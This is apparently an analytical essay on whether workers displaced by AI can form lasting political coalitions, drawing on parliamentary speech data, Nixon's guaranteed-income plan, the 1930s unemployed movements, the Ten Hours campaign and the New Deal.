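Most parties have so far given displaced workers little to unite behind. Chueri and Törnberg collected 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026, and used a language model to find the 5,317 about AI and work. The model agreed with a human coder on 98% of a test sample. They then used it to classify whether each speech described AI as a threat or an opportunity for workers and which responses the speaker proposed.

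Of all the responses mentioned, 55.2% involved investing in AI or helping firms and public services adopt it. Another 21.8% involved regulation or restriction, and 20.6% involved training. Compensation made up only 2.3%, or about 125 mentions in more than three years, even though the category included unemployment benefits, redistribution, shorter working hours and basic income.

The parties disagreed about both AI's effect on work and what to do about it. Radical-left parties described AI as a threat to work in about nine in ten of their speeches with a clear view, and mainly proposed regulation. Greens also tended to see a threat but proposed regulation and investment about equally often. Social democrats described AI as a threat about as often as an opportunity and, on balance, favoured adoption. Liberal, conservative, Christian-democratic and radical-right parties described AI as an opportunity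 in 80% to 86% of their speeches with a clear view, and mainly wanted to speed up its adoption.

The radical right's position is surprising, because Anelli and colleagues found that people more vulnerable to industrial robots were more likely to vote for the radical right. Chueri and Törnberg suggest that its politicians fit AI into their usual language of national strength and the danger of falling behind other countries. A machinist who supports a radical-right party because he feels insecure may be voting for politicians who want more automation. The left might have a chance to win him over, but only if he cares more about automation than about immigration. The party could also change its position quickly if its voters started losing jobs to AI, since it has little record on the issue to defend.

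Even the parties that want regulation don't necessarily want it to protect jobs. Copyright and the protection of creative work and the media was the largest topic within regulation, at 36%. Safeguards against job loss made up 27% of the regulation category, or only about 6% of all the responses mentioned. Another 24% of the category concerned regulation designed to leave room for innovation. A novelist who wants payment for her books and a cashier who wants to keep his job can both call for AI regulation, but a copyright law wouldn't help the cashier.

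Parties in government were also somewhat more likely than opposition parties to present AI as an opportunity, after accounting for party family, country and year. This doesn't show that taking office changes a party's position, but a coalition that helped an opposition party into power should still expect ministers to worry about growth and investment as well as layoffs.

Speeches are an imperfect measure of policy, and politicians gave these before AI had displaced many people. Mass layoffs could make compensation a more common demand. So far, few politicians of any party have proposed income support as a response to AI.

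### From general agreement to specific proposals

The public looks more united than the politicians, at least when questions are broad. ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse* reports that Americans barely differed by party on the Annenberg survey's broad question about regulating AI. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* found a party gap on more specific economic questions. It argues that even those questions were fairly broad, and that polls on detailed policies would probably show more division.

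Democrats and Republicans in American state legislatures have proposed different kinds of bills on AI and work. According to the essay's count of bills from the past three years, Democratic bills mostly limit how employers use AI to monitor staff or make decisions such as hiring and firing. Republican bills focus more on collecting data, encouraging firms to report AI's effects on jobs, and planning for the future workforce. Both kinds are modest, and none of the bills was designed for mass job loss.

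**Retraining** is the easiest remedy for the parties to agree on. Chueri and Törnberg found that party families mentioned training at similar rates. In Canada, people who feared automation were more likely to hold populist and nativist views, but Canadians still preferred retraining and other traditional policies to radical measures such as cutting immigration, according to a summary by the Munk School at the University of Toronto. But "training" can refer to different policies, so the parties agree less than the similar rates suggest. Only 46% of the mentions of training in parliament were about retraining employees. The rest concerned schools or the supply of AI specialists and researchers, which would do little for a laid-off 55-year-old clerk.

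**Layoff rules** could attract both American parties if they only required companies to disclose how many jobs they had replaced with AI. Republicans could see this as better data, and Democrats as a way to hold employers to account. A rule that gave workers a veto over automation would be much harder to agree on. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* predicts demands for such a veto and for bans on AI in particular industries if mass displacement occurs.

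**Taxes on AI** have some support from AI companies. OpenAI has suggested a tax on robots, and Anthropic has floated taxes on computing power. Workers may support them for other reasons. Battiston and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Anelli and co-authors in which people watched a video of a language model doing the main task of their own occupation. The video affected their support for an automation tax and for AI regulation but not for traditional redistribution. In Battiston and colleagues' own experiment, people who had read the pessimistic statement were clearly more supportive of taxing robots than those who had read the optimistic one. Support therefore depends partly on whether people see AI as a threat, and that belief is becoming partisan.

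**Basic income** and other cash payments face the largest party gap. In Di Tella and Rodrik's experiment, 82% of Clinton supporters but only 45% of Trump supporters chose financial help for workers, averaged over all versions of the story. That help was unemployment pay or training for people who had just lost their jobs, a much smaller step than paying everyone an income for life. The figures come from 2018, and a wave of layoffs among Republicans might narrow the gap, as the recession did among the people Margalit followed.

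The remedies that both parties find easiest to accept would do the least for people who have already lost their jobs. For example, a disclosure law would let the public see how many translators have been replaced, but it would give those translators no financial help.

### Nixon's Family Assistance Plan

Even when politicians on both sides are open to guaranteeing an income, they can fail to agree on a bill. In August 1969 President Richard Nixon, a Republican, proposed the Family Assistance Plan, which would have guaranteed a minimum income to families with children, including those with a working parent. A family of four with no other income would have received $1,600 a year. It could have earned $720 without losing any of the payment. After that, the payment would have fallen by 50 cents for every extra dollar earned, reaching zero at earnings of $3,920. Most adults able to work would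 have had to accept a job or training, with exceptions for groups such as mothers of young children.

The House of Representatives passed the plan in April 1970 by 243 votes to 155, but the Senate Finance Committee rejected it that November. Conservatives objected that it would add millions of people to the welfare rolls and weaken their incentive to work. The National Welfare Rights Organization, which represented welfare recipients, also fought it. Its members opposed the work requirement and thought the payment was far too low, since many northern states already paid more. Some liberal senators also voted against the plan in committee. The House passed a revised version in 1971, but Congress dropped the guarantee for families in 1972.

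The two groups of opponents formed a *negative coalition*, an alliance that agrees on what to stop but not on what to put in its place. Changing the guaranteed amount could not have satisfied both, because every increase that made the plan more attractive to welfare recipients would have given conservatives a stronger reason to oppose it. The National Welfare Rights Organization wanted $5,500 for a family of four. Under Nixon's formula, a guarantee of that size would have paid something to families earning up to $11,720, when the median American family income was just under $10,000.

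Congress still came close to agreeing on the plan. The House passed it twice, and Nixon's own support for it weakened before the 1972 election. Congress also kept one part of the wider bill, a guaranteed income for elderly, blind and disabled people, which became Supplemental Security Income. Few people expected these groups to support themselves, so the argument about work incentives was much weaker. The public might not blame people displaced by AI for losing their jobs, but many would still expect them to find new ones. If AI left very few jobs, a work requirement would make less sense and the conservative objection would weaken.

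A basic income for displaced workers could have the same problem. A libertarian may support it as a replacement for existing benefits and the agencies that run them, while a socialist may want it on top of those benefits. Both would tell a pollster that they favour a basic income, but each might vote against the other's bill.

### Whether rules are easier to agree on than money

The failure of Nixon's plan might suggest that a coalition should ask for regulation instead of income support. A rule that stops or delays something can win support from people who want it for different reasons, as local votes against data centres have shown. It needs no visible tax increase, because companies bear the cost first, even if customers later pay part of it through higher prices. Nobody has to decide which of the unemployed deserve help. Rules that keep people in work also protect the purpose and companionship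 that some workers value in their jobs, which an income payment would not replace. Borwein, Magistro and Alvarez found that people who saw AI as an economic threat were more likely to favour policies that delay job loss over policies that help workers adapt.

But regulation can also be harder to agree on. Nationalists who would restrict imports may refuse to restrict an industry in which their country leads, particularly if they think China will overtake it. A law also has to define what it restricts. If a bank installs an AI system in March and dismisses 300 clerks in October, a ban on "AI layoffs" applies only if someone can show that the system led to the dismissals. The bank could say that it was closing branches anyway. Income support for everyone who loses a job, whatever the reason, avoids that dispute.

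It is also easier to compromise over money than over a ban. If one side wants to pay displaced workers $2,000 a month and the other wants to pay nothing, they can settle on $1,000, or on $2,000 for six months. A dispute over whether to ban driverless lorries leaves less room for compromise, though a law could delay them or require a human on board. This advantage has limits, because people can also disagree about who should have to work, as opponents of the Family Assistance Plan did.

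Workers who have lost their jobs and workers who fear losing them may also want different policies. A rule that requires a year's notice before an AI layoff helps a paralegal who still has her job, but not one who lost his last spring. It may even hurt him if law firms hire fewer people because dismissing them has become harder. He would gain more from income support, which her taxes would help fund. Both may be angry at the same software company, but their interests differ as long as she keeps her job.

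A coalition could try to satisfy everyone by demanding both layoff rules and income support. Suppose that 70 of every 100 potential members favour the rules and 60 favour income support, and that the two opinions are unrelated. Then 42 favour both and 88 favour at least one. If members reject any programme that contains something they dislike, the combined programme keeps only 42 of them, fewer than either demand would alone. If they accept what they dislike in return for what they want, it could keep as many as 88. Unions and parties regularly make such bargains, but they have officials who can negotiate them and members who expect the organisation to last long enough to deliver the rest of what was agreed.

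## Organising people who have no workplace

To trade layoff rules for income support, displaced workers need an organisation that can negotiate and then deliver its members' votes. The fifth premise is that they can build one and can penalise those who ignore them. Colleagues in an office see one another every day, and if they all walk out, the work stops. Once their employer has replaced them, they lose both advantages.

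### The collective action problem

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why people who share an interest often fail to act on it. If a campaign wins better benefits for everyone who loses a job, the people who stayed at home receive them too. In a large campaign, one person's help also makes almost no difference. Someone who considers only their own gain will therefore help only if

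p × B > c

where *B* is the value of victory to that person, *p* is how much their help raises the chance of victory, and *c* is what helping costs them. Suppose that a million displaced workers would each gain $10,000 from a new benefit, and that each could help the campaign at a cost of $100 in time and fares. Together they would spend $100 million to win $10 billion. But it pays any one of them to help only if that person alone raises the chance of victory by more than one percentage point, which hardly anyone in a campaign of that size could do.

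Olson thought large groups get round this with *selective incentives*, which are rewards only for participants or penalties only for those who stay away. A union may offer its members legal advice, for example. Small groups need these incentives less. If four AI companies would each save $1 billion by defeating a tax, any one of them could profitably pay for the lobbying on its own.

The calculation leaves out anger, duty and friendship, which bring many people to protests even when they don't expect to change the outcome. But friendship and duty motivate people most when they know one another, and displaced workers often don't. Richards (2002), in *Mobilizing the Powerless*, compared organisations of the unemployed in Britain and the United States between the world wars. Their members moved away in search of work, could rarely afford much in dues, and left when they found a job. The American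 Federation of Labor, then the main US union federation, did not let members stay in their unions after they became unemployed. In Britain, about a million people joined the national unemployed movement at some point between 1921 and 1939, but in early 1933 it had only 100,000 members, about one in thirty of the unemployed.

If a tenth of a group's members leave each month, only 28% of the original members remain after a year, and the organisers have to recruit more people during that year than the group contains to keep it the same size. Rosenzweig (1976), in *Organizing the Unemployed*, writes that the most talented and aggressive members were often the first to find work, so the American groups kept losing their local leaders.

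People who lose their jobs to AI might stay available to organisers for longer, because their old occupation may never recover. But they would lack some things that helped organisers between the wars. Richards found that unemployed miners and car workers were especially prominent in the protests, and many of them had lost work together and already had union experience. In Britain they also met when they signed on for benefits, perhaps twice a week. A graduate who has never been hired has no former colleagues to organise with, and may claim benefits online. Internet groups can help people in the same position find each other, but members can easily leave.

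### The unemployed movement of the 1930s

Organisers overcame some of these problems in the Depression, when American unemployment reached about 15 million. Three radical groups competed to lead the jobless. The Communist Party, which had only 7,500 members at the start of the decade, set up Unemployed Councils. Socialists formed committees in cities such as Chicago, New York and Baltimore. The followers of A. J. Muste, who had run a labour college, built Unemployed Leagues, mostly in small towns and rural areas of Ohio, Pennsylvania and the upper South.

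Unemployed groups were most effective when they got help for particular people. Piven and Cloward, in *The unemployed workers' movement*, a chapter first published in 1977, describe crowds that marched into relief offices and refused to leave until officials paid someone they had turned away. Observers at five New York offices counted 196 demands from unemployed groups over thirty days, of which officials granted 107. Other groups carried evicted families' furniture back into their homes. Such help was a selective incentive, since a woman who went to the group might get her rent paid while a neighbour who stayed at home did not. But she had less reason to return once she had the money.

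Council members did not have to share the organisers' ideology. According to Rosenzweig, early Communist slogans about defending the Chinese Soviets frightened or confused many of the unemployed, and in late 1930 the party's leaders told the councils to concentrate on immediate needs. Some councils in the South, including those in Chattanooga and Atlanta, were the first interracial organisations in their areas. People also followed leaders who were not radicals, such as Father James Cox, a Pittsburgh priest who led 12,000 people to Washington to demand public works and relief. These examples are encouraging for a cross-ideological coalition, although accepting Communists' help with the rent did not necessarily mean agreeing to vote with them.

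The protests won relief money. When Chicago halved relief in 1932, 25,000 people marched through the city centre, and the authorities borrowed enough to reverse the cut. That June, Atlanta abandoned a plan to drop 23,000 families from relief after a thousand people rallied at the courthouse. National spending on relief rose from $71 million in 1929 to $317 million in 1932, and then to $1.8 billion in 1935, after the federal government began paying a share. Protest was only one cause of this increase. Unemployment had also soared, cities were running out of money, and voters had replaced a Republican president with Franklin Roosevelt. Piven and Cloward argue that the protests contributed to the cities' shortage of money by pushing them into spending that only Washington could sustain.

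The movement's leaders wanted more than local concessions. In 1935 the Socialists and others founded the Workers' Alliance of America, and in April 1936 the Unemployed Councils and Muste's Leagues joined it. The Trotskyist writer Shachtman (1936) reported that delegates meeting in a Department of Labor auditorium approved the merger almost unanimously. The Communists accepted half as many seats on the executive board as the Socialists. By the end of the year the Alliance claimed 600,000 members in 43 states. If that was true, its membership equalled about 6% of the nearly 10 million people then unemployed, although some members had jobs on government work projects. Rosenzweig puts the movement's active core in 1933 at perhaps 100,000, less than 1% of the jobless.

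The Alliance declined quickly. It drafted a bill for $6 billion of relief, which Congress rejected by a wide margin. Its conventions shrank from 900 delegates in 1936 to 500 in 1938, and in 1939 Congress cut the wages and security of people on work relief. Its factions quarrelled, and David Lasser, the Socialist who led it, resigned in 1940 to work for the agency that ran the government's work projects. The Alliance dissolved a year later. It had outlasted the presidential election of 1936, but it survived only about five years, even though it was an alliance of radicals who agreed about capitalism and never had to hold left and right together.

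### Whether formal organisation weakened the movement

Piven and Cloward blame the leaders for part of this decline. They argue that the unemployed won relief by causing trouble and lost their influence when their leaders gave up disruption to build a national organisation and lobby Congress. In their view, a government has to deal with unrest but can safely ignore an organisation that no longer causes any.

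Relief officials contributed to the change. New York limited delegations to between three and five people, allowed at most one meeting every two weeks, and forbade staff to grant any relief while a delegation was in the building. Chicago moved complaints to a separate office in 1933, far from the relief stations. Membership in the Chicago groups then fell, and two of their leaders took jobs with the federal relief administration. In Olson's terms, the officials had removed the selective incentive, because people had less reason to join a crowd if a written complaint received the same answer without one.

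The recession of 1937 and 1938 provides some evidence for this view. Small protests broke out across the country, but mostly in places where nobody had organised the unemployed before. Little happened in New York or Chicago, where the Alliance had been strong.

Richards contrasts Piven and Cloward's view with the work of two historians. Lorence, who studied Michigan, agrees that the New Deal absorbed the movement but thinks the unemployed welcomed this and gained from it. The unemployed came to see work relief as a right instead of charity, and they built ties with unions that made them less likely to break strikes. Folsom points out that the Alliance could still be militant. After the 1936 election, the government announced that it would dismiss 475,000 people from work projects. The Alliance brought nearly 3,000 delegates to Washington, and funding rose from $500 million to $655 million.

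The British movement is an even better counterexample. It strengthened its national headquarters in 1929 but held its largest protests in early 1935. That year, 300,000 people demonstrated in South Wales on a single day, and the government suspended its new benefit rates. Disruption can also provoke a backlash. *Disruption, Organization, and Reform*, a critique in the magazine Dissent, notes that Congress passed the Taft-Hartley Act, which restricted unions, in response to the strike wave of 1946 and 1947.

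The order of events also counts against the strongest version of Piven and Cloward's claim. Chicago's complaint office opened three years before the merger, so the national organisation cannot have caused the first losses there. They are more convincing when they say that the Alliance offered its members little to replace what the local groups had obtained for them. A movement of people displaced by AI could have the same problem. If it campaigned only for a national income programme, members would wait years for a benefit that non-members would also receive. It might keep more members by helping them with benefit claims, debts or unfair dismissals in the meantime.

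### Leverage without a job

Displaced workers can still affect other people's strikes. Employers in the 1930s hoped the unemployed would replace strikers, but in 1934 thousands of unemployed people joined the picket lines at the Auto-Lite car-parts factory in Toledo. Piven and Cloward credit them with breaking the employer's resistance. Such support is less useful when an employer has suitable AI software, because the employer then has less need of strikebreakers.

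Votes are the most obvious alternative, since people keep them when they lose their jobs. But votes give people little influence over a politician between elections. In Seattle, the Unemployed Citizens' League won control of half a million dollars in city relief funds, and in 1932 it backed John Dore for mayor. He won by the largest margin in the city's history, then took control of relief away from the league and threatened to use machine guns on unemployed demonstrators. The league needed a credible threat to vote against him at the next election, which is hard to make when many members will have moved or found work by then.

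Displaced workers are poorly placed to run consumer boycotts because they have less money to withhold. People with jobs could boycott on their behalf, but they might struggle to find out which banks use AI to process loans. Much of the AI that replaces office workers is sold to firms rather than consumers, and firms have no reason to stop buying it if it saves them money.

Disruption worked in the relief offices because officials there could grant payments the same day. Today, laws and computer systems determine most benefits, so protesters at a benefits office would face staff with little power to help. A sit-in at an AI company might attract publicity, but it wouldn't stop the company's software from running.

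Organising around local permits avoids some of these problems. A data centre needs land, electricity and usually official approval, and residents can press a county board to refuse approval whether or not they have jobs. Refusal immediately sets back a company that is in a hurry to build. But the company can apply in the next county, and the refusal doesn't stop an insurer in the first county from replacing its clerks with software that runs elsewhere.

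### If employers no longer need workers

AI could also weaken people who still have jobs. Suppose an insurer's claims handlers do $100,000 worth of work a day. If software can do 80% of it, a strike costs the insurer only $20,000 a day, while the strikers lose as much pay as before. But partial automation may give some workers more leverage if the remaining work is indispensable. If no payment can go out without a person's signature, the few people who sign can stop all payments, at least until software can do that step too.

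*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) extends the argument from employers to governments. It argues that people influence society explicitly, through means such as voting and strikes, and implicitly, because states and firms have needed their work and so have had to take some account of their interests. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI did most of this work, a government could raise its revenue from AI companies' profits and rely on automated police and weapons, which do not refuse orders. The paper compares this with states that live on oil revenue and have less reason to listen to their citizens.

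Their argument resembles the theory of democratisation in Acemoglu and Robinson's *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006). In this theory, elites extend the vote because they fear revolution. They could offer money instead, but the poor know that the offer may disappear once the crowds go home. The vote is a more credible promise because it gives the poor power over future policy. In the simplest version of the model, revolution is worthwhile for the poor if

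θ > μ

where θ is the share of income that goes to the rich and μ is the share of the economy's output that a revolution would destroy.

By this formula, AI could make revolution more attractive. In the most extreme of Anthropic's scenarios, In These Times reports, the share of national income that goes to owners of capital rises from 40% to 55% by 2030. If the rich owned all the capital, a revolution that destroyed half of output would leave the poor worse off at the 40% share but better off at 55%. Real ownership is less concentrated, since many workers have pensions. More importantly, the formula assumes the poor could win. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that a state with advanced AI might predict unrest and stop it early. Elites would then have less reason to share power, however angry everyone else became.

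One reply is that people in democracies have the right to vote whether or not they work. Pensioners cannot strike, but few politicians dare to cut their pensions. Oil revenue has not ended democracy in Norway, which had strong democratic institutions before it found oil. In Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, the vote is valuable because it outlasts the threat of revolution. But the theory also allows for coups, which become more tempting when democracy would tax the rich heavily. The right to vote therefore protects displaced workers only as long as powerful people accept the results.

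Timing also matters. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, notes that they assume uninterrupted technical progress, whether or not they say so. Even in Anthropic's extreme scenario, workers receive 45% of national income in 2030. Many employers would still need them, which would leave time to bargain.

### Bargaining before replacement

Some unions have already used their leverage this way. After a 148-day strike in 2023, the Writers Guild of America won a contract that barred film and television studios from treating AI as a writer or requiring writers to use it. The same year, hotel and casino workers in Las Vegas won severance pay of $2,000 for each year of service if technology eliminated their jobs. Dockworkers on the American East and Gulf coasts closed their ports for three days in October 2024, and their next contract kept a ban on fully automated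 equipment until 2030.

These agreements show that workers can win limits on automation, compensation for it, or both, while employers still need them. The casino contract is especially relevant because its members agreed on a payment for people who would no longer be their colleagues. None of the three agreements required a political party's support, and the ban benefits conservative and progressive dockers equally.

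Writers and dockers are unusually well placed to bargain, because studios need new scripts and ships cannot easily unload elsewhere when a whole coast is on strike. Only about one in ten American workers belongs to a union, and few of the programmers and analysts whose jobs are most exposed to AI are members. Like layoff rules, union contracts favour people who already have jobs, since a studio that keeps its current writers can still hire fewer beginners.

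Unions could extend some of this protection by keeping members who lose their jobs. The United Automobile Workers did so in the 1930s, and according to Lorence, formerly unemployed car workers helped it win recognition at Ford in 1941. A modern union could go further and admit graduates who have never found a first job, or let laid-off members vote on contracts. But its employed members would have to approve the change, and they might hesitate to give a vote on their own pay to people who would rather see the money spent on new jobs.

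## Coalitions that lasted: the Ten Hours movement and the New Deal

The sixth premise is that a coalition of displaced workers would survive success, defeat and quarrels. Two alliances did so for more than a decade. In Britain, Tories and radicals campaigned together for a ten-hour factory day from 1831 to 1847. In the United States, industrial workers, Black northerners, farmers and southern segregationists all supported the Democratic Party under Franklin Roosevelt. Both alliances postponed their members' many disagreements instead of settling them, often in ways that harmed people with little say in the matter.

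### The Ten Hours movement

In 1830 Richard Oastler, the steward of a landed estate near Huddersfield, wrote to the Leeds Mercury about "Yorkshire Slavery", his term for the long hours children worked in the county's mills. Oastler called himself a Tory, and most of the movement's founders were Tories and Anglicans from the industrial north, according to the history blogger richardjohnbr (2011). Textile workers organised separately. In 1831 they formed the first Short Time Committees, in Huddersfield and Leeds, to support a radical MP's bill on child labour (Spartacus Educational, *Short Time Committees*).

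Oastler at first hesitated to join forces with them. Roberts (2018) writes in *Richard Oastler, Toryism, Radicalism and the Limitations of Party, c.1807-1846* that Oastler thought the workers should run their own campaign alongside his. But that year they agreed in the Fixby Hall Compact to campaign together regardless of party or religion.

This meant leaving aside the biggest political question of the day, who should have the vote. The radicals wanted far more men to have it. Oastler opposed the Whig government's reform bills, partly because they would take the vote from some labourers who already had it, and partly because he expected mill owners to dominate the new Parliament. On the day reform became law in 1832, he described his politics to a friend: "A Tory? No. A Whig? No, no, no. A Radical? I don't know."

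Roberts argues that Oastler was never a conventional Tory. He defended trade unions, wanted to tax property instead of labour, and attacked rich bishops. The compact therefore joined people whose views on work were already fairly close. A modern equivalent might be a churchgoing Republican who has always supported unions. If he joined a campaign against AI layoffs, that would be little evidence that other Republicans would join too.

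People with different politics could also support the movement's demand. It asked for a ten-hour limit on the working day for women and young people, and men expected to benefit too, because most mills could not run without those workers. A Tory clergyman could support the limit because it gave mothers time at home, and a radical weaver because it restrained his employer. Oastler had another reason, which resembles today's worries about displacement. He thought employers had put men out of work by hiring women and children in their place.

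Michael Sadler, a Tory MP and Oastler's friend, first led the campaign in Parliament. He introduced a ten-hour bill and led an inquiry into factory conditions, but lost his election at Leeds in 1832. Lord Ashley, a Tory aristocrat, took over. The Whigs passed a weaker law in 1833 that limited children's hours. The campaign won the ten-hour day fourteen years later, under the leadership of John Fielden, a radical cotton manufacturer.

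### How the movement survived its quarrels

The first serious quarrel over another issue was about the New Poor Law of 1834, which aimed to make people who could work enter a workhouse to get relief. Leading Tories, Whigs and radicals all supported the law, so opposing it did not divide Oastler from the workers along party lines, and he and many of them fought it together. But his calls to arms in 1837 and 1838 alienated many Tories, and the campaign against the law took time away from the Ten Hours campaign.

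Local committees also began to differ over factory reform itself. In Lancashire, where employers had evaded earlier laws, reformers wanted the government to make mills stop their engines at set times, according to richardjohnbr's *Factory reform in 1840s* (2011). Oastler agreed but did not dare ask for it. Some of the movement's MPs were ready to settle for an eleven-hour day.

According to the Peel Web, a site on British politics of the period, economic depression then weakened the movement for shorter hours, and workers turned to Chartism, the campaign for the vote. Some of Oastler's allies denounced the Chartists, but he never did. Between 1838 and his imprisonment for debt in 1840 he was close to their militant wing, although some Chartists refused to work with a Tory.

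The alliance lasted through four general elections from 1832 to 1841, so it meets the standard for a lasting coalition, but it never became much of a voting bloc. Oastler came closest in 1837, when he stood twice at Huddersfield as an independent backed by Tories and radicals and lost the second contest by 22 votes. In 1841 he supported several Conservatives, but Robert Peel's government then refused to repeal the New Poor Law or back Ashley's bill.

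Elections also put less strain on the Ten Hours coalition than they would on a similar one today, because most mill workers could not vote. A radical spinner could campaign beside a Tory landowner for ten years without having to choose between their candidates, whereas displaced workers in a modern democracy would face that choice every few years.

### The Act of 1847 and the landowners' motives

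Ashley introduced another ten-hour bill in January 1846 but resigned his seat soon afterwards over the Corn Laws, the tariffs on imported grain that kept food prices and farm rents high. Rural voters had elected him to defend the tariffs, but he had come to favour repeal. Fielden took over the bill, which failed by ten votes, according to Spartacus Educational's *1847 Factory Act*. A year later it passed both houses with large majorities.

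The timing suggests that landowners supported a limit on factory hours as revenge against mill owners, who had campaigned for the repeal of the Corn Laws. Parliament repealed those laws in June 1846, and landowners could now strike back by supporting a limit that cost them nothing. Friedrich Engels argued more broadly in *The Ten Hours' Bill* (1850) that the landed aristocracy, bankers, shipowners and other groups threatened by industry gathered behind the campaign whenever it drew public attention.

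Resentment probably won the bill some votes, but it cannot explain the whole movement. Tories had helped found the campaign fifteen years before repeal, and the Commons had voted for a ten-hour day in 1844 before Peel's government made it reverse the decision. Ashley favoured both repeal and shorter hours. By 1847 Peel had also fallen from power, and an industrial recession had weakened the case against the bill, as richardjohnbr's *Factory reform legislation of 1840s* (2008) points out. Mills that were already short of orders had less to lose from a shorter day. To measure the effect of resentment, one would have to compare how the same MPs voted on factory hours before and after repeal.

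The workers cared less about the landowners' motives than about their votes. In June 1847 the movement's Lancashire committee thanked Ashley, Fielden, a duke, several bishops, Liberal MPs and clergy of all denominations. Ashley wrote in his diary that the bishops' support had "already converted the hard mind of a Chartist Delegate" (quoted in Gash, 1973, *The Ten Hours Act and its Supporters*).

The campaign resumed after its victory because employers soon began evading the law. They kept mills open from 5.30 in the morning to 8.30 at night and moved people in and out in relays, so inspectors could not easily tell whether any one woman had worked more than ten hours. A new law in 1850 confined the work of women and young people to between 6 a.m. and 6 p.m., with an hour and a half for meals. This made the limit enforceable, but it allowed ten and a half hours a day and raised the maximum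 week from 58 hours to 60.

The workers gave up two free hours a week in exchange for a rule that employers could not easily evade. Younger children did worse, because the new twelve-hour window did not apply to them until 1853. People were already arguing about whether labour laws protect workers or eliminate their jobs. In the Commons debate recorded in Hansard's *Factories Bill*, one speaker argued that a proposed change to the bill would throw many children out of work.

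### The New Deal coalition

The Ten Hours movement had one demand and no party. The coalition behind the New Deal, Roosevelt's programme of economic recovery and reform, had a party, and its members could seek different laws because each could support the others' laws in return for support for its own.

| Partner | What it gained | What it accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial workers | Union rights and a minimum wage | Weak labour protection in the South |
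| Black northerners | Relief, public jobs and places in new unions | No federal law against lynching or segregation |
| White southern politicians | Federal money for a poor region, much of it under local control | Stronger unions in the North |
| Farmers | Payments and higher crop prices | Limits on how much they planted |

Southern Democrats were willing partners at first. *Rethinking the New Deal*, a La Vie des idées piece on the work of the historian Ira Katznelson, says they voted with northern Democrats for the major laws of 1933 to 1937 and sponsored several of them. They had great power because the South was almost a one-party region, where members of Congress kept their seats for decades and rose by seniority to lead committees.

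Roosevelt kept southern Democrats in the coalition by avoiding civil rights. When Black leaders asked him to support a law against lynching, he said that southerners would "block every bill I ask Congress to pass". Katznelson calls the northern liberals' attitude "pragmatic forgetfulness", according to The American Prospect. Black voters in the North, most of whom had supported the Republicans since the Civil War, moved to the Democrats anyway because they needed relief and jobs.

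Black southerners, few of whom could vote, lost the most. According to Perea's *The Echoes of Slavery*, when the government paid cotton farmers to plant less, white landowners usually took land away from Black tenants first, and many kept the payments they were supposed to share. The programme, which was meant to rescue farmers, thus put many farm workers out of work. Tenants could complain to county committees, but no Black farmer in the South sat on one.

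The Wagner Act of 1935, which gave workers a legal right to form unions and bargain collectively, also left out farm and domestic workers. Southern Democrats supported it largely because of that exclusion and because most national unions excluded Black workers, according to Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Fear, Southern Democrats, and the New Deal* (2013). Charles Houston, a lawyer for the civil rights organisation the NAACP, asked Congress to extend the act to farms and private homes. The American Federation of Labor did not support him and helped keep a ban on racial discrimination out of the law.

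### Why Social Security left out farm and domestic workers

The Social Security Act of the same year created old-age insurance, a pension scheme funded by payroll taxes. It too left out farm and domestic workers. In the 1930 census, 65% of Black workers had such jobs, compared with 27% of white workers. Historians disagree about whether southern politicians demanded the exclusion to keep Black workers poor and dependent.

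Perea thinks Congress excluded workers by occupation as a substitute for race, because an explicit racial exclusion would have offended northern liberals. Southern agriculture relied on Black workers who had no other income, and federal benefits might have allowed them to refuse bad wages. Perea sees the same pattern across the main New Deal laws.

DeWitt (2010), a historian employed by the Social Security Administration, disagrees in *The Decision to Exclude Agricultural and Domestic Workers*. He traces the idea of excluding these workers to Social Security's designers, who doubted that the government could collect taxes from scattered farms and homes. Roosevelt's cabinet committee overruled them and included everyone. Then the Treasury secretary, Henry Morgenthau, surprised his colleagues by asking Congress to leave out farm and domestic workers because the tax office could not cope.

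The House committee agreed almost unanimously to Morgenthau's proposal to leave out farm and domestic workers. Only 4 of the committee's 18 members were southerners, and no southerner spoke for or against the proposal when Morgenthau made it. Even Houston, who wanted a single federal benefit for everyone, conceded that the cost of collecting the tax "would practically consume the tax itself". About three-quarters of the excluded workers were white. Congress had brought farm and domestic workers into the program by 1954.

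Critics of the administrative explanation note that Britain already collected contributions through stamps that employers stuck in workers' books. DeWitt answers that American officials had studied the British system in 1934 and rejected it as complicated and open to fraud. *Left Out* adds that unemployment insurance schemes abroad commonly excluded the same groups, and that the American experts knew their foreign counterparts well. Rader (2023) offers a third explanation in *Delineating Agriculture and Industry*, which is that Congress had already separated farm policy from industrial policy in 1933, with labour standards only for industry, and that the main union federation did not press for farm workers two years later.

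DeWitt has the better evidence on who proposed the exclusion from old-age insurance. Perea quotes a Virginia congressman discussing how many elderly Black people would qualify for benefits, but the exchange concerned a separate, state-run programme of means-tested payments. But southerners' silence in the hearings doesn't show that they were indifferent. They didn't need to ask for an exclusion the Treasury was already requesting, and southerners chaired both committees that handled the bill. DeWitt also accepts that race probably influenced their objections to federal standards for the means-tested payments.

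Whichever explanation is right, the exclusion shows that any broad coalition may abandon its weakest members. The people left out had the fewest votes and the weakest organisations, so their partners risked little politically by dropping them. In a coalition of displaced workers, those members might be freelancers or graduates who have never had a job. A law that based benefits on past payroll records would be simpler to run, but it would exclude both groups without anyone having to argue that they deserved less.

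### How the coalition came apart

The New Deal coalition broke up partly because it succeeded. The Wagner Act helped the Congress of Industrial Organizations (CIO), a federation that broke away from the American Federation of Labor to organise whole industries, including unskilled workers. Many of these workers were Black, and the CIO's unions had practical as well as moral reasons to include them. The CIO's national policies were more egalitarian than the practices of some local branches, which continued to discriminate. Still, Rader notes that the pay gap between Black and white workers narrowed in this period.

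One CIO union even tried to organise the farm workers whom the Wagner Act left out. *Challenging the New Deal's "Contemptible Neglect"* describes how the union began with food packers and canners, because the law counted them as industrial workers. The union hoped to use these members as a base for organising in the fields.

These unions changed the Democratic Party. In *Racial Realignment*, reviewed by U.S. Studies Online, Eric Schickler argues that Black Americans and their CIO allies did much to link economic liberalism with civil rights in the late 1930s and 1940s, long before national leaders did. Feinstein and Schickler studied state party platforms from 1920 to 1968 and argue that by the mid-1940s northern Democrats were under much more pressure than northern Republicans to support civil rights.

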